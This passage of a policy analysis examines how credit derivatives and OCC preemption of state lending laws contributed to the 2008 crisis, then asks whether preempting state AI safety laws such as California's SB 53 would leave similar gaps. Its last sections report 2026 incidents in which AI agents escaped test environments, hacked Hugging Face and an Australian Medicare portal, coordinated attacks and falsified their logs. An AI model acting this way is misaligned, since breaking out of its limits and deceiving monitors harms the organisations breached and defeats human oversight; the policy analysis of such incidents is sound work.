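The commission found that derivatives did harm in three ways. First, credit default swaps encouraged risky lending. Banks turned home loans into mortgage-backed securities, which pass borrowers' payments on to investors. They then pooled many of the riskier securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO has layers, called tranches, and the top tranche loses money only after losses have wiped out everything below it. Stulz (2009) explains in *Credit Default Swaps and the Credit Crisis* that a pool of securities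 rated BBB, a fairly low grade, could back a CDO with perhaps 70% of its value rated AAA.

AIG insured the top tranches of CDOs. For example, it sold protection on the two most senior tranches of Adirondack, a $1.5 billion CDO that Goldman Sachs created in 2005, mostly from home-mortgage securities. Those two tranches made up 88% of the deal. Banks that bought AIG's protection on tranches they held could often set aside less capital, so the swaps made CDOs easier to sell. Demand for CDOs created demand for mortgage securities and for the loans behind them. The commission thought that AIG's $79 billion of protection had helped to launch this market and inflate the housing bubble.

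The timing fits only part of that account, because AIG helped to build the market but had largely stopped taking on new business before the worst loans were made. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2014) reports that AIG began selling these swaps in 2003 and decided near the end of 2005 to stop, although deals already under way kept its exposure growing until about mid-2006. Loans made in 2006 and 2007 later had particularly high delinquency rates. Other insurers were still selling protection, and some banks held the top tranches themselves, including Merrill Lynch, whose managers discovered that it had $55 billion of them.

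Loan data also link credit default swaps to subprime mortgage defaults. *Subprime Mortgage Defaults and Credit Default Swaps* (Arentsen, Mauer and colleagues, 2015) used a database of more than 90% of the subprime mortgages that private firms securitised between 2003 and 2007 to compare mortgage pools covered by credit default swaps with pools without coverage. Defaults were higher in the covered pools. Within those pools, loans made after the coverage began, or shortly before, had an even higher delinquency rate. The pattern held across zip codes and across the quarters in which lenders made the loans.

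Investors may have bought protection on pools they already expected to do badly, in which case the swaps did not cause the poor lending. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because, within the pools, lenders seem to have become less careful around the time protection became available. The timing doesn't rule it out, though, since an investor might have seen a pool getting worse and bought protection early. The study is still the best direct evidence for the commission's claim about lending.

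The second kind of harm came from synthetic CDOs, which contained swaps instead of mortgage securities. In Stulz's example, a trust raises $1 billion from investors, puts the money into Treasury bonds and sells protection on $1 billion of subprime mortgages. If defaults cause a $100 million loss, the trust sells $100 million of its Treasuries to pay the buyers of protection. Its investors lose as much as if they had owned the mortgages, without anyone having made a new loan.

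Synthetic CDOs were bets on mortgage securities, so any number of them could refer to the same security. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Goldman Sachs packaged and sold $73 billion of synthetic CDOs between July 2004 and May 2007. These referred to more than 3,400 mortgage securities, 610 of them at least twice. Stulz points out that losses on a synthetic CDO move wealth from one side of the bet to the other without reducing the total. But those transfers could still do harm if the losers were heavily indebted banks and the winners were hedge funds with no duty to rescue them.

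Stulz notes that investors wanted more exposure to subprime mortgages than lenders could supply. Synthetic CDOs met some of that demand without further lending, so banning them might have reduced the losses on existing mortgages while encouraging lenders to make more bad ones.

### How AIG ran out of cash

The third kind of harm was the failure of AIG. At the end of 2007, it had sold credit default swaps on $527 billion of debt, including $78 billion of CDOs backed by mortgages and other assets (the commission's figure is $79 billion). Many of its contracts required it to give the buyer cash as collateral if the market value of the CDOs fell, even if none had defaulted. The buyer held the cash as security and would return it if prices recovered.

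AIG usually had to post cash only for losses above a threshold, which depended on its own credit rating. Suppose AIG had sold protection on $79 billion of securities with a threshold of 8%. It would not have to post cash for the first $6.3 billion of losses, but if a downgrade removed the threshold, it would have to post cash for those losses too.

| Event | Fall in the securities' value | Loss AIG may leave uncovered | Total cash AIG must have posted |
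|---|---|---|---|
| AIG sells the swaps | None | Up to $6.3 billion | None |
| The securities fall by 5% | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion | None |
| The securities fall by 20% | $15.8 billion | $6.3 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Rating agencies downgrade AIG | $15.8 billion | None | $15.8 billion |

In the last step, AIG must immediately come up with another $6.3 billion, even though the value of the securities has not changed. Rating agencies downgrade a company when it looks weak, so the demand comes when lenders are least willing to lend to it. From then on, AIG must also cover the full amount of any further fall in the securities' value.

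The thresholds in AIG's real contracts varied. In December 2007 they were 8% with Merrill Lynch, 4% with Goldman Sachs and zero with the Royal Bank of Scotland. A downgrade had much the same effect as in the example. On Friday, September 12, 2008, buyers' demands for collateral totaled $23.4 billion. On Monday all three major rating agencies downgraded AIG, and the total rose to $32.0 billion. Société Générale accounted for $5.6 billion of the increase. AIG had posted $19.6 billion by then, which left it $12.4 billion short. The same day it paid $5.2 billion to firms that had borrowed securities from its insurance subsidiaries. The Federal Reserve rescued AIG on Tuesday.

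An ordinary insurer does not face demands like these. Stulz observes that if a hurricane turns away from the coast at the last minute, the insurer pays nothing, but AIG had to hand over cash as soon as investors feared a loss. If investors were too pessimistic, AIG would later get some of the cash back, but it had to survive until then.

There is some evidence that the market was too pessimistic. Financial firms widely used an index of credit default swaps on subprime mortgage securities to value their own holdings. *The Bear's Lair* (Stanton and Wallace, 2011) found that during the crisis, prices for the top-rated part of this index did not fit any reasonable assumption about mortgage defaults. Swaps may therefore also have done harm outside the commission's three channels, by supplying prices that made other firms' losses look larger.

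AIG was short of cash in a panicking market, but it had also made a bad bet, and its losses were at least partly real. McDonald and Paulson tested its executives' belief that the securities were "money good", or certain to pay in full. The New York Federal Reserve bought the CDOs from AIG's customers and cancelled the swaps, paying 58% of face value for the Adirondack tranches. By September 2014 the CDOs had recorded write-downs of only 1.3%, but many write-downs appear only when a CDO matures. McDonald and Paulson cite a study with fuller data that found average losses of 26% on similar tranches from 2004 and 44% on those from 2005.

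### Who would have lost if AIG had failed

The commission wrote that the government rescued AIG because it feared "cascading losses" across the financial system. The evidence on direct losses from the swaps is less alarming than that phrase suggests. If AIG had gone bankrupt on September 16, its customers would have kept the cash it had already posted and lost most or all of the $11.4 billion it still owed them. McDonald and Paulson compare the shortfalls at the six banks owed the most with those banks' capital. Société Générale had the largest shortfall, $4.2 billion, or about 7.6% of its equity. Goldman Sachs's was $2.5 billion, or 5.4%.

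Those losses are serious but not fatal. However, the banks would also have lost their protection just as the CDOs were falling in value, and some might have sold their CDOs at any price, which would have pushed prices down further. Nobody outside these firms knew the figures at the time, so a bank deciding whether to lend to Goldman Sachs that week had to guess at them.

Goldman's position also helps resolve the dispute between Stout and Pirrong over who bought AIG's swaps. Goldman told SIGTARP, the inspector general for the federal bailout programme, that it did not own the CDOs on which it had bought protection. It had sold equivalent protection to clients who did. Stout was therefore right that Goldman held swaps on bonds it did not own, but the protection ended up with firms that were hedging, as Pirrong argued.

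Stulz thinks that if AIG had gone bankrupt, its default on ordinary debt would have been far worse than its default on the swaps. That debt included about $20 billion of short-term notes of the kind that money market funds held, and investors were already pulling out of those funds.

AIG had also made the same bet without derivatives. It lost at least $21 billion on mortgage securities bought through its insurers' securities lending. McDonald and Paulson calculated that these losses would have left several of its life insurers insolvent without the rescue, though Dinallo had maintained that they would have stayed solvent. Other firms didn't need swaps to make the bet either. At the end of 2007, AIG's exposure to property, including its swaps on mortgage debt, was almost four times its equity. Citigroup's ratio was slightly higher and Bank of America's slightly lower, even though McDonald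 and Paulson left credit default swaps out of both. Federal regulators supervised both banks closely.

Still, swaps made the bet much easier to take. AIG needed only a good credit rating to insure $78 billion of CDOs, whereas it would have had to raise $78 billion to buy them. It also had to disclose very little. Its 2006 annual report gave only one total for all its credit default swaps, and AIG did not publicly mention the swaps on CDOs until August 2007. Rules on capital and reporting would have addressed both problems. Compulsory clearing might have helped less, since Stulz thinks AIG's contracts were too specialised for a clearing house to handle.

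### The two dissents

Peter Wallison, who had also criticised Stout's proposal, disagreed with nearly all of the majority's account. In *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Dissenting Statement*, Wallison (2011) argued that the crisis would not have happened without federal housing policy. He said the government had pushed lenders to relax their standards, which produced 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all American mortgages. Other rich countries had housing bubbles in the same years, some of them larger, but suffered only small housing losses when the bubbles burst. Wallison concluded that loan quality had mattered more than the size of the bubble.

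The majority replied that the main instruments of this policy, the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had "followed rather than led" Wall Street into risky lending. Among loans to borrowers with credit scores below 660, 6.2% of those that Fannie and Freddie had bought or guaranteed were seriously delinquent at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3% of those securitised by other firms. This is strong evidence against housing policy as the main cause of the worst loans. Even if Wallison was right, his argument would not settle how much derivatives contributed, because bad loans can be necessary for a crisis while swaps determine how far the losses spread.

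He considered AIG an outlier, since it was the only company known to have failed because of its credit default swaps. He compared blaming swaps for AIG's failure to blaming lending when a bank fails. He added that although Lehman Brothers had been a major derivatives dealer, the commission found no sign that its failure to honour those contracts had caused significant losses at any other firm.

Lehman's collapse is good evidence that a large dealer can fail without bringing down its trading partners. It is weaker evidence about AIG, which had sold protection on a huge scale without hedging. The government rescued AIG, so the effects of letting it fail are unknown. Fear can also spread before any losses occur. A month before Lehman collapsed, the New York Federal Reserve was still trying to find out who was exposed to Lehman's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts, according to the Financial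 Crisis Inquiry Commission.

The other three Republicans were closer to the majority. In *Dissenting Statement*, Hennessey (2011), Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas rejected single-cause explanations, including those that blamed unregulated derivatives. But they also accused the majority of naming too many causes, and limited their own list to ten they thought essential. They distinguished credit derivatives from all other derivatives and held that the others had not mattered. That is a fair criticism of the majority, whose finding covers a market of $673 trillion in notional value without identifying which parts of it did the damage.

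### Which derivatives did the damage

Interest-rate and currency contracts made up most of the market, and there is very little evidence that they contributed to the crisis. AIG had more than $1 trillion of interest-rate swaps, but they do not feature in accounts of its collapse. The commission's case against such contracts is the same as Born's, that the hidden links they created between large firms worsened the panic.

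Stulz describes how that might happen even at a dealer whose trades all cancel out. If the dealer fails, its customers must replace their hedges in a chaotic market, and some may be unable to. Customers who cannot judge the danger therefore have good reason to leave early. In March 2008, customers of the investment bank Bear Stearns tried to transfer their contracts to other dealers and eventually found none willing to take them. This suggests that ordinary derivatives can speed up a run on a weak firm. Nobody has measured the size of this effect in 2008, and Stulz does not think derivatives caused Bear Stearns or Lehman to fail.

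Credit default swaps on companies also came through the crisis fairly well. When Lehman failed, the central trade registry had recorded swaps on its debt with a notional amount of $72 billion. Sellers owed more than 91 cents on the dollar, but most firms had both bought and sold protection, so only $5.2 billion changed hands after the registry netted their positions. AIG's swaps on corporate loans and prime home mortgages covered $379 billion of debt and lost about 0.1% of that.

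The clearest damage came from swaps on risky mortgage securities. These swaps helped finance poor loans, multiplied the bets on those loans and drained AIG of cash. Even the Mercatus Center's *Credit Default Swaps and Regulatory Reform*, which denies that credit default swaps were a fundamental cause, accepts that their use to trade mortgage risk "exacerbated losses".

AIG's $79 billion in swaps on mortgage-backed CDOs was about one part in 8,500 of the total notional amount of the market that Congress had freed from regulation. AIG sold its first one three years after the CFMA. The entire credit default swap market was only about $180 billion in 1998. When Congress excluded credit derivatives from regulation in 2000, it could not have studied the ones that later did the most harm.

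None of this research measures the effect of the CFMA itself. Arentsen and colleagues compared loans with and without swap coverage, but lenders made all of them after the law passed in 2000. McDonald and Paulson did not examine how regulators had supervised AIG. The law took effect across the whole country at once, so no group of states or firms stayed under the old rules to serve as a comparison. Britain is also a poor comparison, because it had dropped its own rule against such contracts in 1986 and the market was international, with AIG running its swaps business largely from London.

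It is also unclear what would have happened if Congress had rejected the bill. The CFTC's 1993 exemption would have stayed in force, along with the doubt about whether it covered swaps on securities. That doubt might have made banks reluctant to rely on AIG's protection, or the CFTC might have used its remaining powers once the market grew. But AIG and the banks might instead have signed the same contracts under English law.

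## What happened when states were barred from policing mortgage lenders

In 2004 a federal agency exempted some mortgage lenders from state lending laws that their competitors in the same states still had to obey. Researchers can compare the two groups and check the results against states that had no strict lending laws. The CFMA applied nationwide from the start, so it allows no such comparison. The mortgage case therefore gives better evidence of what happens when federal law displaces a state safeguard.

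### State laws against predatory lending

Congress had already overridden state limits on first-mortgage interest rates and fees in 1980, as *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2011) explains. In 1982 it overrode many state restrictions on adjustable-rate and other unconventional mortgages. It enacted no federal safeguards in their place until 1994, and those applied only to loans with very high rates or fees. By 2005 the safeguards covered less than 1% of refinancing and home-improvement loans.

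North Carolina passed the first modern state law against predatory lending in 1999. Its main restrictions applied to loans with upfront fees above 5% of the amount borrowed, compared with 8% under the federal statute. Before making such a loan, a lender had to consider whether the borrower could repay it, and the borrower had to receive counselling. The law also banned some repeated refinancings, as well as prepayment penalties (charges for paying off a loan early) on mortgages below $150,000. By January 2007, 20 states and the District of Columbia had laws stricter than the federal one.

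White and colleagues studied 1.2 million loans and found 13% fewer prepayment penalties in states with these laws. Defaults were lower too, although that result varied with the type of loan and how they classified the laws. They could not rule out that other differences between the states affected lending. The 2004 rule helps with this problem because it changed the law for only some of the lenders in a state.

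### The OCC's 2004 rule

A bank in the United States can choose a state or federal charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. In 1996, the Office of Thrift Supervision, AIG's supervisor, exempted federal savings and loans, or thrifts, from state mortgage laws. McCoy and Engel (2012) write in *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* that, as state laws multiplied, national banks lobbied the OCC for the same advantage.

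In January 2004, the OCC adopted a rule that barred states from applying their laws on credit terms to national banks, including laws on interest rates, repayment schedules and the size of a loan relative to the value of the home. General contract, tort and criminal law mostly still applied. The rule also protected the banks' mortgage subsidiaries, even though states had chartered them. A companion rule barred states from enforcing certain laws that still applied to national banks, such as those against discrimination in lending.

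The rule left different lenders in the same state under different laws:

| Lender | State anti-predatory-lending law | Federal banking supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| National banks and their subsidiaries | Exempt from 2004 | OCC |
| Federal thrifts and their subsidiaries | Exempt from 1996 | Office of Thrift Supervision |
| State banks and thrifts | Applied, unless the state waived it | Usually the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation |
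| Independent mortgage companies | Applied | None |

The OCC still supervised national banks, with about 1,700 examiners. John Hawke, who headed the agency when it issued the rule, argued that examiners could punish abusive lenders without burdening honest ones. But McCoy and Engel point out that federal regulators mostly addressed risky mortgages through guidance, so they could choose not to act when a bank ignored it. The OCC had therefore replaced binding state rules with supervision that depended heavily on its willingness to act.

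### Lending and the later bust

*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2017) used the rule to study how easier credit affects the economy. It measured each county's exposure by the share of home-purchase loans that OCC-regulated lenders had made there in 2003, which ranged from 5% to 88%.

The method compares lending before and after the rule, in counties where national banks were important and counties where they were not, and in states with and without strict lending laws. Suppose that in states with such laws, lending grew by 40% in counties with many national-bank loans and by 30% in the others, a gap of 10 points, while in states without them it grew by 25% and 30%, a gap of minus 5 points. The estimated effect of the rule would be the difference between the two gaps, 15 points. Subtracting one gap from the other removes the influence of anything that affected national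 banks equally in both groups of states.

Di Maggio and Kermani estimate that, in states with strict laws, annual lending after the rule rose by about 11% more in the tenth of counties with the largest national-bank presence than in the tenth with the smallest. Some of their estimates are as high as 15%. They associate the extra lending with house prices growing about 3.3 percentage points faster each year and with 2.2% more employment in businesses such as shops and restaurants. Loan delinquencies fell by about 30% during the boom, probably because borrowers in difficulty could refinance or sell at a higher price.

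In the bust, annual lending fell by 21% more in the same counties, where national banks had been most important, and house prices and employment also fell further. Delinquencies, which had been lower during the boom, rose by about 30% more.

Several checks support the result for the boom. Lending in the counties followed similar trends before 2004. The rule had no significant effect in states without strict laws, where none was expected. Di Maggio and Kermani also found the effect on lending and house prices when they compared only neighbourhoods within 10 or 15 miles of a border between a state with a strict law and one without.

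The evidence on the bust is weaker, as the researchers acknowledge, because the rule changed lending in 2004 and many other things had changed by 2008. The size of the effect on house prices is also uncertain. An earlier draft, *Credit Induced Boom and Bust*, estimated an 18% increase in lending and a 19% rise in house prices. The later manuscript puts the effect on annual house price growth at 3.3 percentage points in its summary but 6% in one passage.

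Di Maggio and Kermani also calculate that the supply of credit explains between 17% and 30% of the national boom and bust in house prices. Not all of that can be attributed to preemption, because the calculation starts from growth in lending by every kind of lender, including the independent companies that the rule did not exempt.

### Defaults on the exempt banks' loans

County data cannot show whether the national banks' own loans got worse. *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012) used data on individual loans and found that default risk rose more among loans exempt from strong state laws.

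The 2010 version of Ding and colleagues' study, *The Preemption Effect*, covers about 1.1 million loans from 2002 to 2006 that lenders had sold to private investors. Most of the loans went to riskier borrowers. The researchers counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. They compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, in states with and without strong laws, and adjusted for borrowers' credit scores, local house prices and unemployment.

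The clearest result was for fixed-rate refinancing loans. Before the rule, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 35% lower in states with a strong law than in states without one. Afterwards they were only 14% lower, so the ratio of the odds in the two groups of states rose by about 32%. The same ratio rose by about 10% for independent companies, which still had to follow state law. Ding and colleagues treated that 10% as the market's general deterioration and attributed the remaining increase, about 20%, to preemption.

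In states with strong laws, national banks' odds of including a risky feature in a fixed-rate refinancing loan rose by about half between 2002–2003 and 2005–2006, relative to national banks in other states. The increase for independent companies was about 18%.

The 2010 version found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing loans and none on loans to buy a home. The result for purchase loans makes sense because most state laws restricted refinancing more tightly. The adjustable-rate result is harder to explain, because the published 2012 article describes its findings as most robust for those loans. Both versions find harm in refinancing, but they differ on where it was clearest, so the 20% figure is weak evidence by itself.

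The sample is also limited to loans still active in December 2006, so it leaves out borrowers who had already defaulted or refinanced. It excludes loans that banks kept on their own books, and almost a quarter of the loans in the wider data came from California.

Another difficulty is that lenders could change regulators. JPMorgan Chase, with $649 billion in assets, switched from a state to a national charter in the second half of 2004, and HSBC switched at about the same time. Both were major subprime lenders. If riskier lenders became national banks after the rule, national banks' loans would get worse on average even if no bank changed its standards. Preemption could still have caused that decline, since it gave lenders a reason to switch. Di Maggio and Kermani's estimate is less exposed to this problem because it holds each county's national-bank share at its 2003 level, before these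 switches.

### The OCC's reply

At an April 2010 hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, its chairman, Phil Angelides, told federal bank regulators, "You tied the hands of the states and then you sat on your hands." According to Medill (2010), John Dugan, then head of the OCC, denied that preemption had caused the weak lending standards. In *Statement of John C. Dugan* (2010), he accepted that inadequate consumer protection had contributed to the losses, but he thought the more basic problem was careless lending, especially by unregulated mortgage lenders and brokers.

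The OCC's figures support him on the national picture. *The Economic Impact of Eliminating Preemption of State Consumer Protection Laws* (Mason, Kulick and Singer, 2010) cites the OCC's estimate that national banks and their subsidiaries made about 10% of subprime loans in 2006. Their share of a wider group of risky loans made from 2005 to 2007 was 12% to 14%. Research on both sides had interested sponsors. The American Bankers Association paid for this paper, and a programme for state attorneys general helped fund the study by White and colleagues, who criticised preemption.

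Most subprime loans came from lenders that states could still police, and many states did not police them well enough. This is a strong argument against the claim that preemption caused the mortgage crisis, but not against the narrower claim that national banks' loans got worse once state law no longer applied.

The change was larger in states that had passed strict lending laws than in the nation as a whole. Columbia Law School's *Anti-Predatory Lending Laws Lead to Fewer Foreclosures* reports that national banks' share of subprime lending rose from 9% to 20% between 2004 and 2007 where stricter state laws had previously applied to them. Ding and colleagues report that the share of high-cost loans made by exempt lenders, including federal thrifts, rose from 16% to 46% in states with strong laws over the same years. Part of that increase may reflect the collapse of independent subprime lenders,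 which began in late 2006.

The two sides also compare different groups of lenders on loan quality. The OCC said national banks' loans had lower foreclosure rates than loans from state-regulated lenders, a group that includes independent mortgage companies. McCoy and Engel compared only banks and thrifts, and found that state banks had the lowest default rates from 2006 to 2008. Federal thrifts had the highest default rates in 2007 and 2008, followed by national banks. Both claims can be true, because independent companies made the worst loans. McCoy and Engel did not adjust for the kinds of borrowers each group served, so their comparison cannot show that preemption caused the difference.

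Federal regulators were sometimes stricter than state ones. Di Maggio and Kermani cite research by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues showing that federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. But federal agencies also competed for banks, whose fees funded them. In 2007, Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, left the OCC for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had presented itself as less antagonistic. Countrywide's fees soon made up about 3% of its new regulator's budget. Both agencies already exempted their banks from state lending laws, so the attraction in this case was gentler supervision.

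### Whether state laws cut useful credit

Studies of the state laws' effect on credit are mixed. White and colleagues' review of the research found little effect on the total number of subprime applications or loans nationwide, although stricter laws reduced lending. North Carolina's subprime market shrank after its 1999 law. The laws generally did not raise the cost of loans, and where stricter ones did, the increase was small and limited to fixed-rate loans.

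The laws were meant to stop some loans, so a fall in lending is not necessarily a loss. Anthony Pennington-Cross and colleagues found that the laws reduced risky loan features, including prepayment penalties and a lack of proof of income, without a significant change in borrowers' credit quality. This suggests that lenders offered similar borrowers safer loans. Still, Di Maggio and Kermani's results imply that lifting the restrictions brought benefits for a few years, including more jobs. A state that kept its restrictions would have given up those benefits in exchange for a milder bust.

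Compliance costs are harder to judge. In *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements* (2004), Whalen, an OCC economist, examined how bank shares responded when the OCC announced that it would override state lending laws. Whalen concluded that the laws had particularly burdened smaller banks operating in several states. But Mason and colleagues report that shares in comparable state-chartered banks did about as well, although the OCC had not exempted those banks. Investors may have expected states to exempt their own banks too, as Georgia did, or the gains may have had little to do with compliance.

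Mason and colleagues also argue that state rules often protect local businesses from competition, but their clearest examples, such as a Florida law that stopped out-of-state banks from operating cash machines, are not lending laws. They quote the law professors Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, who accepted that uniform federal rules could be more efficient and blamed "the failure of federal law to offer a suitable alternative". Mason and colleagues deny that federal law had failed but agree that preemption is compatible with stricter federal rules.

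### The courts, Congress and the OCC since 2004

In *Watters v. Wachovia* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a national bank's mortgage subsidiary did not have to register under a state's licensing law. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), it rejected part of the OCC's companion rule and let state attorneys general sue national banks to enforce state laws that still applied to them. The ruling did not restore the state lending laws the OCC had displaced, and the subprime market had already collapsed.

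The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limited the OCC's power to preempt state laws. The 2004 rule had displaced state laws that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" a national bank's powers. Under Dodd-Frank, a state consumer financial law generally gives way only if it discriminates against national banks, "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers (a test from a 1996 Supreme Court case), or is overridden by another federal law. The OCC must consider state laws case by case and support its decisions with substantial evidence. The banks' state-chartered subsidiaries lost their exemption.

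Dodd-Frank also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau's mortgage rules apply to every kind of lender, and states may set stricter ones. But for swaps, Congress kept the states out and relied on federal rules.

The dispute continued after the new limits took effect in July 2011. That same day, the OCC issued a rule that preserved its earlier preemption decisions without reviewing them case by case. The Treasury Department had already objected that the proposed rule effectively removed the "significantly interferes" test from the statute. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court told lower courts to assess how much a state law actually interferes with a bank's powers. The case concerned a New York law requiring banks to pay interest on escrow accounts, which hold borrowers' money for property taxes and insurance.

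In December 2025 the OCC proposed to let national banks decide whether to pay such interest, and to declare that federal law overrides New York's requirement and similar ones in other states. These laws involve much less money than the lending laws of 2004, but the OCC was again deciding how much state regulation the banks it regulates should face.

### What carries over to derivatives and AI

The mortgage results do not apply directly to derivatives. The OCC displaced state lending laws that were only a few years old, named the practices they restricted, and could be enforced by officials and often by borrowers. Officials seem not to have used the old gambling laws against swap dealers, so preempting those laws probably had a smaller direct effect than the OCC's rule. A closer comparison would be a federal bar on state insurance rules for credit default swaps, if New York had been enforcing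 such rules in 2000.

AI safety laws are closer to the lending laws in being recent and specific. But the lending laws restricted the product, while California's SB 53 mainly requires planning and disclosure. Preempting SB 53 might therefore change what the public knows about AI models before it changed the models. The effect would also be harder to measure, because there are only a few large developers, a federal statute would probably exempt them all from state law at once, and the disasters these laws address are rare.

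The mortgage case is most useful for judging federal replacements for state law, because national banks' loans appear to have become riskier even under an experienced federal regulator. A federal AI agency could leave a similar gap if it relied on guidance where states had imposed binding duties.

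## Whether preempting state AI laws would leave similar gaps

The swaps market before 2008 lacked both information for regulators and money set aside against losses. State AI safety laws address the lack of information but do very little to ensure that money is set aside. What the country would lose if Congress preempted these laws depends on how they work in practice. Their first real test was a series of break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

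### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In June and July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the agents were in effect trying to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 of them found a message board that agents had improvised, and around 700 joined the attack. Agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

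OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the agents could do. One of its security officials, John Lindsay, told California legislators in August that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data. A transcript of that hearing, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), also records that Anthropic checked about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its model Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the organisations had names very similar to those of the test's intended targets.

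A breach at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then hacked a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

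The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes a similar assurance from the prime minister.

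Of the 83 days between the break-in and the email, about 54 passed before OpenAI documented the incident and 29 afterwards. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery could have shortened only the second period. Finding the breach sooner would have required closer monitoring of the agents, which is a matter for safety standards rather than reporting rules.

### What California's law has produced so far

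AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted such laws. New York's does not take effect until January 2027, so nearly all the practical experience comes from California's SB 53, in force since January 2026.

None of these break-ins appears to have triggered its duty to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Jonathan Snow, the office's deputy director for homeland security, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold."

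Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, described that threshold as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and said it left "gaping holes." Those figures come from the act's definition of a catastrophic risk. The act's list of reportable incidents is somewhat wider and includes any loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

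The list also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, and agents falsified their logs, so Cal OES could have argued that the incident was reportable. Instead, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law does not require AI companies to tell the state about all their cybersecurity incidents.

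The public does not know how many reports Cal OES has received. When Bauer-Kahan asked, Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public-records laws and that Cal OES will publish only an annual, anonymised summary. So the lack of public filings is only weak evidence that companies are ignoring the law, though Bauer-Kahan thought it unclear whether anyone was complying. Cal OES was also slow to prepare. It had opened a secure portal for reports, but in August it was still briefing developers on their duties and writing procedures for extreme incidents.

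Another duty fits these break-ins better. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes the statute, which requires the summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. This duty plausibly covers an agent that escapes during testing, but the summary can only describe dangers the developer has looked for. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the filings could become a formality unless Cal OES analyses them and shares what it learns.

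The law's publication duties help outsiders check whether developers keep their commitments. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have violated SB 53 with its latest model releases. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that, according to the group, OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so. The accusation is unproved, but the group would have had much less basis for it without a published commitment.

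California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. His office announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September, in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company in mid-November. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The other main charge is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

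Much of this lawsuit could probably have gone ahead without SB 53, because public nuisance is a centuries-old doctrine and the bans on deceiving the public apply to every business. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public.

So far, the evidence supports the view that the country would lose little without SB 53. Snow acknowledged that officials had learned of the break-ins from voluntary disclosures, not from reports the law required. Bauer-Kahan expected OpenAI's promised post-mortem to be more useful than anything the state would receive under SB 53.

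But the law is less than a year old, and its supporters always saw it as a beginning. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy while letting the state check companies' claims. They think California must now ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face incident (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

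State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, stricter bill would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Wiener has an obvious interest in this claim, and an audit might have missed the software flaw. If he is right, though, SB 53 failed to cover the incident because California chose a weaker law, and the state can still pass a stricter one.

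### One break-in under four sets of rules

Suppose that in early 2027 a large Californian developer is testing an unreleased agent. The agent breaks into an American hospital's billing system and copies some files, and the developer discovers this in its logs. In one version nobody is hurt, while in the other the intrusion disables some of the hospital's equipment and a patient is injured.

The table shows which AI-specific reporting duties would apply. The moratorium is the House version, treated as if Congress had enacted it in 2025. The last row covers the case with no enforceable state laws and no federal statute, only the voluntary arrangements.

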